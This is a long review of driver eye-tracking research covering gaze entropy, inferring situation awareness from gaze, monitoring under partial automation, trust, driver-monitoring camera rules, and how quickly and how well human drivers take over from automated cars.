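Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that gaze moves to area j when it leaves area i. Suppose a driver always looks at the road, the mirrors, the speedometer and the phone in that order, then starts again. Every move is certain, so Hₜ is 0, even though the stationary entropy is 2 bits. If the driver instead picked the next area at random from the other three each time, Hₜ would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A driver who follows a rigid routine may miss an unexpected hazard, but looking around at random isn't good monitoring either.

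Papers also differ on whether two successive fixations in the same area count as a transition. If each of driver B's fixations falls at random according to the shares in the table, the transition entropy is 0.85 bits with repeats included, and 1.44 bits with repeats left out and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. A short recording or a driver who makes few fixations can also lower the stationary entropy. Twenty fixations, for example, can produce at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, however many areas there are.

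Experiments confirm that entropy has no fixed meaning. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 39 students who simultaneously kept a moving target inside a square, watched four gauges with help from an automated warning system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and responded to radio messages. Stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58 bits when the target was harder to control, but it was higher in the group that received more radio messages (0.72 bits against 0.58). Transition entropy changed in the same directions. A harder target and more messages both made the job more demanding, so a supervisor could not tell from entropy alone whether somebody was overloaded.

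Findings on driving experience conflict too. Arutyunova, Burashnikov and colleagues studied 380 people in a simulator and another 241 on real roads for *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* (2025). More experienced drivers had lower stationary entropy and higher transition entropy in both settings. But the paper also cites a study in which experienced drivers scored higher on both measures. In other research it reviews, alcohol raised stationary entropy and lowered transition entropy, while a night without sleep raised both.

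A driver's eyesight and the lighting may also affect gaze. *Eye-head coordination and dynamic visual scanning as indicators of visuo-cognitive demands* reports a simulator experiment in which gaze entropy fell when contact lenses blurred the drivers' vision. Kunst, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Gaze During Driving*, found that 20 people driving on real roads spread their gaze more widely from side to side by day than at night.

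The best pattern can even change within a few seconds. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Using eye tracking to study the takeover process in conditionally automated driving*, includes an experiment in which pilots took over from an autopilot after a malfunction alert. The pilots who took over fastest looked around widely before the alert, narrowed their gaze while finding the right controls, and widened it again once they were flying. An average over the whole flight would have hidden these changes, so entropy is more useful when researchers calculate it for each phase and also report where people looked.

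### Inferring situation awareness

Researchers want to know whether drivers understand the traffic around them, as well as where they look. In a common test of situation awareness, researchers pause the simulation and ask the driver questions about the scene. This interrupts the driving, and a pause during a takeover would disrupt the takeover being studied. Estimating situation awareness from gaze would avoid the interruption.

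Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021) tried to produce such a measure in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*. They used data from 32 people aged 22 to 29, all but three of them men, who each watched 33 videos on a monitor. The videos lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed a three-lane road from the driver's seat of an automated car, with five or six other vehicles around it. In 16 scenarios, a vehicle braked to a stop and the driver would have had to take over. After each video, participants chose a manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving left, and then rebuilt the scene from memory by placing the other vehicles and indicating how fast each was going.

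The rebuilt scene provided the ground truth that the model had to predict. Zhou and colleagues scored it on errors in the number of vehicles, their positions, and their speeds relative to the participant's car. They scaled the errors and weighted them equally to get a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect). The average was about 0.71.

They then trained LightGBM, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the score from 16 gaze measures, including the number of fixations on the road and on each mirror, the length of fixations, the size of saccades, and pupil diameter. The best version used nine of these measures and was off by an average of 0.096, compared with 0.102 for linear regression, a far simpler method. Adding other information, such as the length of the video and the participant's decision time, reduced the error to 0.085.

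The paper also reports a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and actual scores, but this is hard to compare with the other models' correlations. One of them, XGBoost, had a larger root-mean-square error than a random forest model but a much higher correlation, at 0.69 against 0.41. Zhou and colleagues ran these models in different software, which may have calculated the correlation differently. The average errors are probably a safer guide, and they show only a small gain over linear regression.

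The length of the videos may account for some of the model's success. People remembered less after the one-second videos, which also left time for only a few fixations. The number of fixations given to a model therefore partly indicates how long the video was. A driver in a real car looks around continuously, so that clue would be missing.

The most useful gaze measure was the number of fixations on the rear-view mirror. More fixations there generally went with higher scores, while more fixations on the road went with lower scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that time spent looking at the road left less for the mirror, which makes sense in a memory test that counts every vehicle, including those behind. But what a model treats as good situation awareness depends on the scores used to train it, and favoring the mirror over the road would have been the wrong strategy in the San Antonio crash,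 where the only vehicle that mattered was straight ahead.

### Later models

Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi (2024), in *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, estimated a slightly different quantity, the driver's readiness to take over. They took 15 video clips of drivers' faces, each about 12 seconds long, and two people rated each driver's readiness from 1 to 5 at two-second intervals. A neural network then predicted the ratings from the previous two seconds of head position and gaze, with an average error of 0.363 points. Its main technical advance over Zhou's model is that it uses the order of events, so it can distinguish a driver whose eyes are returning to the road from one whose eyes are leaving it, even if both spent the same time looking away.

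The ground truth is weaker, however. Nobody in the clips took over a car, so the network was trained to match two people's impressions of a driver's face. The raters gave low scores to drivers who looked at the mirrors, the reverse of what Zhou and colleagues found. Kazemi and colleagues explain that these drivers looked at the mirrors for a long time because they had been told where to look. The raters might have given a higher score to a brief mirror check before a lane change.

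In *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculated separate gaze scores for perceiving, understanding and anticipating a situation, and found that all three correlated with how well people drove in VR. Separate predictions for each road user, like those of Biswas's model, would be more helpful to a car than a single score for the whole scene, because the car could then point out a cyclist the driver had missed.

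Knowing the context also seems to improve predictions. In a 2017 simulator study by Braunagel and colleagues, gaze on the road alone predicted readiness to take over with about 60 per cent accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues report. Kazemi and colleagues give 79 per cent for the system that also used the complexity of the traffic and what else the driver was doing. (How well gaze predicts takeover time is a separate matter.)

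### Why models need testing on new people

Zhou and colleagues tested their model by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 1,056 recordings into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They do not report keeping each participant's recordings in the same part. If the division was random, the model would have trained on about 30 of each participant's 33 recordings whenever it was tested on the rest.

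This can make a model look better than it is. Suppose one participant has unusually small pupils and a very good memory for traffic. The model can learn that small pupils go with high scores and then do well on that person's remaining recordings by identifying the person rather than measuring their awareness. That association won't help it predict another driver's scores. The risk is realistic here because average pupil diameter was the second most important gaze measure in the model. Kazemi and colleagues divided their data by time, not by person, so their reported error may be too low for the same reason.

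The remedy is to train the model on all the recordings from every participant but one, test it on the person left out, and repeat this for each participant. Accuracy usually falls, but the result is closer to what a car would achieve with a new owner. If a manufacturer lets the system adjust to each driver during the first few drives, a fair test would give the model a short initial recording of each new person and test it on what follows.

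Adjusting to the driver makes sense because people differ a great deal in how they normally look around. In the on-road part of their study, Arutyunova and colleagues found correlations between experience and gaze entropy with magnitudes of only 0.13 to 0.17 at each of the two sites. Experience accounted for roughly 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in entropy between drivers, so a driver's entropy is almost useless for judging how experienced they are. It would be equally risky to conclude that a driver with 60 per cent of their gaze on the road centre is monitoring worse than one with 85 per cent, because the first may check the mirrors more or the eye tracker may be less well calibrated for them.

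If the same person's figure drops from 85 to 60 per cent on a similar stretch of road, something has probably changed. Their eyesight, their habits and any constant error in the tracker can't explain the drop, because they are the same in both measurements.

Crash researchers use the same reasoning. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* compares moments before crashes and near-crashes with other moments in the same drivers' trips. Tasks that needed more than two glances or button presses multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 2.3, and tasks that needed only one or two multiplied them by 1.4. If the study had compared different drivers, much of the effect could have come from reckless people who also used their phones a lot.

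When the same people are recorded under two conditions, the order and length of the recordings can still affect the results. Stokanović and colleagues recorded 24 people resting, then driving on a clear motorway for about ten minutes, then driving in fog for about two. Nine of 13 measures related to the spread of gaze differed between the clear and foggy drives, as did four of five measures of blinking. But the foggy drive always came last and was much shorter, so tiredness, practice, a slipping headset or the length of the recording might explain part of the difference. An experiment on automation can largely avoid this problem by having everyone drive for equally long with and without automation, and having half the people start with it on.

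## Do drivers keep watching once the car drives itself?

Drivers tend to watch the road less when the car steers and controls its speed for them. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

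The studies measured behaviour in many ways, so Vasta and Biondi converted each result into a standardised mean change, which is the difference between the two kinds of driving divided by a standard deviation. If the share of time drivers spend looking away has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a change of 0.5 raises that share by 5 points. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small change, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Positive numbers in the table mean the measure was higher under automation.

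| Outcome | Pooled change | 95% confidence interval | Simulators against roads | Sign of publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 | No significant difference | Yes |
| Looking away | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 | No significant difference | No |
| Non-driving tasks | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.76 in simulators, 0.11 on roads | Yes |

The last column matters because journals are more likely to publish significant results, which can make a pooled effect look larger than it is. The result for looking away passed the test for this bias and is the firmest of the three, but results varied across the studies behind it far more than chance would explain. The Q statistic, which would be around 36 if every measurement reflected the same underlying change, was 114. In one road study in the review, by Biondi and Jajo, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and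 at the touchscreen under automation. In another, by Mueller and colleagues, the two groups of ten drivers did not differ.

What counts as looking away is also debatable. Vasta and Biondi included glances at the instrument panel and a wider spread of gaze, either of which could be part of good monitoring. A Level 2 driver has to check the panel to know whether the automation is still on. But drivers also looked less at the road and mirrors, by 0.62, so the definition can't account for the whole result.

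The figures for non-driving tasks are much less reliable. The large effect in simulators comes from only three groups of participants, and the small effect on roads was not statistically significant. People are probably more willing to text in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, while most of the road studies restricted phones or had researchers monitoring the drivers, according to Vasta and Biondi. The effect for ordinary drivers on their own could be anywhere between the two figures, or outside them.

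Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored when the car drives itself and find other things to do, which brings their workload back up. This could explain why they look away more even if supervising takes as much effort as driving. The idea is hard to test, because workload would also stay the same if automation saved no effort. When drivers had a second task in both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding in questionnaires (a difference of 0.58). Without a second task, the ratings did not differ significantly. Automation may therefore free up some effort that people notice mainly when they have another use for it.

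### Why some experiments find almost no change

In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) found that twelve people in a simulator barely changed where they looked when the car took over the steering. The participants went round an oval track at 29 km/h. The road was marked by white lines on a grassy plane, with no traffic or scenery. Control switched between the driver and the automation several times in each session, and drivers kept their hands on the wheel during the automated stretches, ready to take over.

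In some automated stretches, the software replayed each participant's own earlier steering. Participants saw the same scene as when they had been driving, so any change in their gaze had to come from the fact that they were no longer steering. In other stretches, everyone saw the same pre-recorded drive.

Mole and colleagues measured how long the car would take to reach the point people were looking at. The average was 2.00 seconds in manual driving, 2.17 seconds in the replays and 2.22 seconds in the pre-recorded drives. At this speed, people looked less than two metres further ahead under automation. In a bend, drivers look at a point on the road ahead, follow it as it comes closer, then shift their gaze to another point further on. They did this under automation too, but followed each point for slightly less time.

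These findings are compatible with the meta-analysis because the two works measured different things. Mole and colleagues examined where on the road people looked, while Vasta and Biondi mainly examined whether they looked at the road at all. Someone who spends half the drive reading messages may still look two seconds ahead during the other half.

The task also made monitoring unusually easy. There was nothing else to look at, and each automated stretch was too short for anyone to get very bored. Drivers knew where on each lap they would get control back. By contrast, the drives in Vasta and Biondi's review lasted up to three hours, and many of the cars had touchscreens. A Level 2 driver on a familiar motorway has far more opportunity and reason to look elsewhere.

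Mole and colleagues propose using their results as a baseline, though they do not expect them to apply directly to ordinary roads. They reason that a driver who is only monitoring should look around much as when driving, so a large difference suggests that something else has the driver's attention. The baseline would be less useful for spotting a driver who is daydreaming, because the researchers could not rule out that the eyes partly follow the motion of the scene automatically, as they do when people watch videos.

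### What happens with repeated use?

A single session cannot show what people do once the novelty wears off. Vasta and Biondi's review includes several studies that recorded people on real roads for weeks or months. In one, Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers looked away more often and for longer in total. Their longest glances were longer, but their average glance was not. They were also more likely to browse on their phones.

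Dunn and colleagues collected data for at least a year from two groups of drivers. When the automation was on, the group of 30 looked away more and did more tasks with their eyes or hands, but the group of 120 did not.

Drivers choose when to turn the automation on, which weakens comparisons between periods with it on and off. If they use it mostly on quiet motorways, they might have looked away more there anyway. Cooper and colleagues avoided this problem by telling 30 drivers which mode to use, and found no difference between the modes in how much drivers did other things with their hands. When the same drivers could choose the mode themselves, they did these things less than under either instruction. Being told which mode to use may therefore have affected their behaviour more than the automation did.

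*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites four-week trials on limited-access roads in which drivers became more likely from week to week to be distracted during automated driving and to take their hands off the wheel. The cars had 2017 systems, which monitored drivers differently from newer ones.

Comparisons between new and experienced users support this. In two of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, only people already experienced with automation did more non-driving tasks when it was on. But people who buy and regularly use such a system may already have been more inclined to do other things while driving.

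Nkusi and colleagues ran a more controlled test in a simulator. Each participant made the same 25-minute city commute five times over 9 to 13 days, with a tablet for videos and quizzes within reach. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. Their trust, measured before each drive, rose over the first few sessions, while the share of time they spent looking away stayed at around 20 per cent. Their glances away seemed to get longer until the fourth drive, but the researchers did not test this statistically. Glances can get longer without changing the total time spent looking away if there are fewer of them. For example, two five-second glances take as long as ten one-second glances.

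Another 23 people drove with a system that reached its limits five times per drive, for example in heavy rain, and issued a takeover request four seconds before switching off. This group trusted the system less and looked at the instrument panel more. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing the limits kept trust and monitoring at a better level. But this group already gave lower trust ratings before the first drive, so part of the difference in trust must have another cause. The two groups also took part in separate studies several months apart, so they may have differed in other ways.

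Still, what drivers experience probably matters more than how long they drive. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met. Someone who has driven 20,000 kilometres on clear motorways may not know how the car deals with a stationary vehicle, or may have read about it in the manual and forgotten. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control (which controls only speed and distance) on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth, but they forgot the limitations they had not met.

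Owners' accounts are more reassuring than the gaze data. In the survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, respondents generally said they monitored the car most of the time, and only 1 per cent said they rarely watched the road. They may be right, since a driver who looks away for 20 per cent of a journey is still watching most of the time. But that percentage is a poor guide to how long each glance away lasts or what is ahead when it begins.

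### Does gaze show how much drivers trust the car?

If people watch less because they trust the car more, gaze could reveal their trust without a questionnaire. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the usual method, in which researchers record how often and how long a person looks at the area where the automation is working, and treat more looking as a sign of less trust. It cites Hergeth's suggestion that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than many other behaviours. It also reports that attempts to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

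Differences between drivers with low and high trust in the automation fit the theory. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, the low-trust group checked driving-related areas more often, and the high-trust group spent longer watching videos. The low-trust group also had larger pupils in the first part of the experiment, which the paper attributes to greater mental workload. Looking at the road instead of a bright video might also have enlarged their pupils.

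An individual's trust in automated cars seems fairly weakly related to how much they watch them. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* studied people crossing on foot in front of automated cars. Those with more trust tended to spend less time watching the cars, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and those that were ranged from −0.25 to −0.34. Squaring these shows that trust accounted for only about 6 to 12 per cent of the variation in watching. Trust was somewhat more strongly correlated, at up to 0.44, with time spent looking at the far side of the crossing. Pedestrians and drivers have different things to watch, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what a car could infer about its driver.

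Studies disagree about whether drivers' trust correlates with where they look, as Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) note in *How Can I Trust You?*. One reason is probably that other things also affect where drivers look. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) had 14 people ride in the driver's seat of a real automated car on an empty test track. While doing a visual task on a phone, participants looked up at the road about once every four seconds at 30 km/h and once every three seconds at 50 km/h. The paper lists gaze and reaction time, but not trust, among the things that depended on speed. Its summary says that trust varied with the task drivers were doing, but its analysis of variance found no significant effect of task on trust at either speed.

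A car that treated every extra look at the road as a sign of distrust would often be wrong, because the driver may have just noticed a lorry drifting towards them.

### When is it reasonable to look away?

Drivers can sensibly watch the road less if the car can reliably drive without their attention. Reading is therefore reasonable in a Level 3 car within its set conditions. In a Level 2 car, which can fail without warning, reading is over-reliance even if the car has worked perfectly for months.

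A Level 2 driver may have less than three seconds to notice a hazard. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h when a stationary vehicle comes into view 200 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 112 metres to stop. That leaves 88 metres, or 2.9 seconds, for the driver to notice the vehicle. A driver who glances at a screen just as the vehicle appears, and keeps looking for longer than that, will look up too late to stop. An unlit car at night would come into view later and leave less time, or none.

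Drivers also need to watch more when conditions get worse. Ebinger and colleagues tested whether they do, with 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car who could watch YouTube on a tablet. In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the automation was reliable. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly, and participants thought bad driving could cost them half their payment. The table shows the averages.

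| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |
| Times the driver took control | 1.3 | 3.3 |

In the second, riskier drive, drivers trusted the car less, watched the road more and intervened more often. This was a sensible response to the higher risk, although they still spent over a quarter of the time looking at the tablet. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice would normally have increased trust, which would have made these differences smaller.

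In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers who experienced this early in the drive monitored more at first, then returned to about their starting level. Trust fell, then recovered more slowly than it had fallen. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, also found that trust dropped after takeovers and malfunctions and recovered with trouble-free driving, and that telling people about the system beforehand could prevent the drop.

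It is hard to say whether the drivers in Ebinger's experiment were right to relax again. The car worked properly for the rest of the drive, but they could not have known it would. A swerve also attracts attention by itself, while a car driving smoothly towards an obstacle does nothing to make a driver watching YouTube look up.

Researchers can therefore learn more about whether someone relies on a car too much by checking whether they look up when the risk increases, and whether they do so before the car has made a mistake. How much they monitor the car on average is a weak measure of overreliance.

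### Can a camera make drivers pay attention?

Many cars now have a driver-monitoring system, which uses one or more cameras facing the driver to estimate where they are looking and warns them if they look away too long. Older Level 2 systems usually checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Nkusi and colleagues explain that United Nations Regulation No. 171 requires newly approved systems to use the driver's gaze to detect visual disengagement, or head posture if gaze is unavailable. The driver may then take their hands off the wheel while watching the road. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also scores driver monitoring.

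Nkusi and colleagues built a system for their simulator that combined two rules:

| Source of the rule | When the warning starts | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Gaze away from the road for over 5 seconds without a break | 0.2 seconds of looking at the road |
| Euro NCAP protocol | Gaze away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds | 2 seconds of looking at the road |

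The warnings used lights, colours on the display and sounds. If the driver did not respond, they became more frequent, then told the driver to take control, and finally announced that the system was shutting down.

Under the five-second rule alone, a driver could look at a phone for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, looking away 96 per cent of the time without a warning. Under the Euro NCAP rule, they would get a warning early in the third long glance. But that rule allows two glances of 4.9 seconds in every half-minute, and the car in the earlier example would travel 150 metres during each.

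Looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds is enough to cancel the warning, but it is shorter than a typical fixation and hardly long enough to work out what is happening in a busy street. Even a driver who meets the two-second requirement may still be thinking about the message they were reading.

In the last of the five drives, Nkusi and colleagues tested whether this monitoring helped participants respond when the automation failed. The car failed to respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and a construction barricade about 50 metres beyond it, while the display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, participants had 5.8 seconds from the sign to the barricade. The table shows how the two groups responded.

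| Response | No earlier limits (22 people) | Earlier limits (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Everyone had gaze monitoring, so the experiment cannot show how many more people would have crashed without it. The warnings may well have helped keep the time spent looking away at around 20 per cent. What the collisions do show is that drivers can have a system modelled on current rules and still react too late to a large obstacle. (Why some people look straight at a hazard and do nothing is a separate question.)

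Vasta and Biondi cite experiments in which sounds and vibrations reduced distraction during automated driving. They recommend sounds over visual warnings because a message on a screen gives the driver another reason to look away from the road. A warning only works if the camera detects that the driver has looked away, which Ford's system failed to do in the San Antonio crash.

Studies on real roads provide much less evidence about whether gaze warnings restore attention. Distraction increased in the four-week trials despite whatever monitoring the cars had, but newer cars use different monitoring. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar drivers with and without gaze warnings over several months, and record how soon they look up after each warning and what they look at. They would need both measurements because a driver can silence the alarm by looking up briefly and then return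 to the phone. A driver who checks the car ahead and the mirrors has probably started monitoring again.

Nkusi and colleagues suggest that future systems consider a driver's gaze over the whole trip and count glances longer than about one second, even if none lasts five. This makes sense in cities. If a pedestrian appears 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the driver has 1.1 seconds to notice them, under the same assumptions about reaction and braking. But a system that strict would need to distinguish a look at a phone from a look at a mirror, or it would keep warning people who were monitoring properly.

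## How fast and how well do people take over when asked?

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver has to look up, work out what is happening, put their hands on the wheel, and steer or brake. The table below shows an example with invented times. The driver was texting when the car detected a crash ahead and gave them 7 seconds to take over.

| Time since the request | Event |
|---|---|
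| 0 s | The car beeps and displays a message |
| 0.9 s | The driver's eyes reach the road |
| 1.9 s | Both hands are on the wheel |
| 2.9 s | The steering wheel turns past 2 degrees |
| 7.0 s | The car would have reached the crash |
| 20 s | The driver is keeping to the lane as steadily as usual |

Researchers might record this driver's response as 0.9, 1.9 or 2.9 seconds, depending on which event they treat as the end of the takeover. The standard ISO 21959 ends the takeover time when manual driving starts. According to a 2026 review of 100 articles by Liang and colleagues, some researchers take this to mean when the driver is physically ready, such as having hands on the wheel, and others take it to mean when the driver makes the first deliberate input. The review uses the second meaning, with the common threshold of steering beyond 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10 per cent.

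The point at which a study stops timing a takeover can change its conclusions as well as its averages. The review cites two studies in which drivers got physically ready about equally quickly in different scenarios. An experiment that stops timing at physical readiness could find that heavy traffic makes no difference, even if drivers then take longer to decide what to do.

Drivers who look at the road early do not always take over early. In the first experiment in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (Ch, Fortier and colleagues, 2024), 24 people texted in a simulator and had either 10 or 30 seconds to take over. Usually they stopped texting once and started driving. In these cases they first looked at the driving scene after 7.3 seconds on average and took over after 8.0. In a minority of takeovers, drivers looked up, went back to the phone, and only then took over. Their first look came after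 1.4 seconds, but they took over after 11.9.

Even the first deliberate input comes early in the takeover. Ch and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car, and takeover time does not include that period.

### What affects takeover time?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. Thirty-four of the averages come from drivers who responded to an event on the road without being asked to take over.

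The table shows what happened when studies compared two conditions directly. Zhang and colleagues gave every study equal weight, whatever its size.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device, against none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, against alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, against none* | +0.49 s |
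| Visual task without a handheld device, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, against none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual request only* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

What drivers are holding seems to matter more than what they are looking at. Someone who is texting has to put the phone down and move their arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant, and found that a handheld device added only 0.56 seconds to a typical takeover of 2.15 seconds.

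Urgency had a larger effect in the same model. With little or no risk of a collision, drivers typically took 3.43 seconds to take over instead of 2.15. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. Takeover times are therefore a poor measure of how quickly people can respond, unless the situation is urgent. This might also be why the review found no clear effect of age, although reactions generally slow as people get older.

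The effect of practice suggests that many published average takeover times are too low for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. Participants also knew that the experiment was about automated driving. Someone who has used a Level 3 car for months without a single request would probably respond more like a participant in their first takeover than in their second.

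### Why the average is misleading

The 2.72 seconds is an average of the mean times from different experimental conditions. Its standard deviation of 1.45 seconds therefore measures how much those conditions varied, not how much individual drivers did. A car maker needs to know how long the slowest drivers take, because they are the ones who run out of time.

In one condition of a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task responded to an audible request in dense traffic. Liang and colleagues give their mean takeover time as 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17. To estimate the slowest times from these two numbers, we have to assume a distribution. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve) is a reasonable assumption. Its parameters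 are

σ² = ln(1 + (1.17/3.52)²) = 0.105

μ = ln 3.52 − σ²/2 = 1.206

and the time that 99 per cent of drivers would beat is

exp(μ + 2.326σ) = 7.1 seconds.

The slowest 1 per cent of drivers would therefore need over 7 seconds, twice the mean, and Körber's experiment gave drivers 7 seconds. This estimate depends on the assumed distribution. With a normal distribution, the slowest 1 per cent would need over 6.2 seconds, and only about one driver in 700 would need more than 7. Many of these experiments have about 20 participants, far too few to show which distribution is right for the slowest drivers.

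A driver who makes their first input at 7 seconds has already reached the obstacle, so the deadline for taking over is earlier. Braking to a stop from speed v at a deceleration a uses up v/2a seconds of the time budget. The cars in Körber's experiment were travelling at 120 km/h, so braking at 7 m/s² would use up 2.4 of the 7 seconds and leave 4.6 for the takeover. Under the log-normal assumption, about one driver in six would take longer than that. Those drivers could still change lanes, but that is harder in dense traffic.

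The average takeover time may also leave out the drivers in most danger. Zhang and colleagues point out that it excludes anyone who never responds, a problem that time to first fixation shares. If 19 of 20 drivers take over in 2.7 seconds on average and the last one hits the obstacle without reacting, the reported mean is still 2.7 seconds.

Conditions that slow the average driver usually slow the slowest drivers by more. Across the 397 conditions with both a mean and a standard deviation for takeover times, the two had a correlation of 0.82. If they rise in proportion, as they would if a phone made every driver 30 per cent slower, each second added to the mean in Körber's example adds two seconds for the slowest 1 per cent.

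### When is a fast takeover a poor one?

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver acts. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature but no agreed standard.

Minimum time to collision is one of the most common measures of how well a driver takes over. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, so a car 50 metres from a stationary vehicle and travelling at 25 metres a second has 2 seconds left. The minimum is the smallest value during the manoeuvre, and a larger minimum suggests a safer takeover. Researchers assess lateral control by how far the car strays from its lane position, how sharply the driver steers, or how strong the sideways acceleration is. They also count crashes, which matter most but are often too rare to compare.

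Each of these measures can mislead if used alone. A driver who brakes very hard may achieve a large minimum time to collision but be hit from behind. Good lane-keeping on an empty road doesn't show that the driver would have noticed a motorcycle.

Suppose two drivers each have 7 seconds to take over after a request. One swerves into the next lane after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror, and the other checks it and steers after 3 seconds. The second takeover is better, although it took twice as long. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, typically when they had little time or a high mental workload. Short takeover times are also common in emergencies, so a low average may reflect dangerous situations rather than capable drivers.

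Ch and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which tasks such as texting did not lengthen takeover time but made drivers worse at keeping to their lane afterwards. Measuring only takeover time would have missed this harm.

### How much time should the car give?

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds, but recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Speed explains some of this variation. Liang and colleagues cite a study that found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Under the braking assumption used above, stopping takes up 1.6 seconds of the budget at 80 km/h and 2.6 seconds at 130 km/h, so drivers have less time to think at higher speeds.

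Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the time budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. They describe outcomes as following an inverted U as the budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, drivers overreact or crash. A longer budget improves outcomes by giving drivers time to understand the situation, but outcomes get worse once the budget is unnecessarily long. For example, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

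The inverted U is a hypothesis about the general shape and has not been fitted to data. Its "outcome" combines safety, comfort and efficiency. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, with most of the decline coming from inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver, so a graph of crashes alone might level off. Preferences also differ. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

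Ch and colleagues tested one way that giving drivers more time to take over could do harm. Drivers went back to their phones in an estimated 11 per cent of takeovers when they had 30 seconds, compared with 3 per cent when they had 10. In a second experiment, people played a guessing game by text message and tended to finish the round before driving if they were near the end. Going back to the phone did not make their driving measurably worse, but the road was straight and had only one other vehicle on it.

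Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer, the time left after a takeover, by subtracting typical takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten studies. The average buffer was 6.0 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But eight of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one, so the result partly reflects which budgets the experimenters chose to test and is weaker evidence than it appears.

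### Can gaze predict the takeover?

A car that adjusts the time budget has to predict the takeover. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested how much such predictions improve with information about the driver's state. They had 57 people take over nine times each with a 7-second budget, while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty in varying traffic. They analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers.

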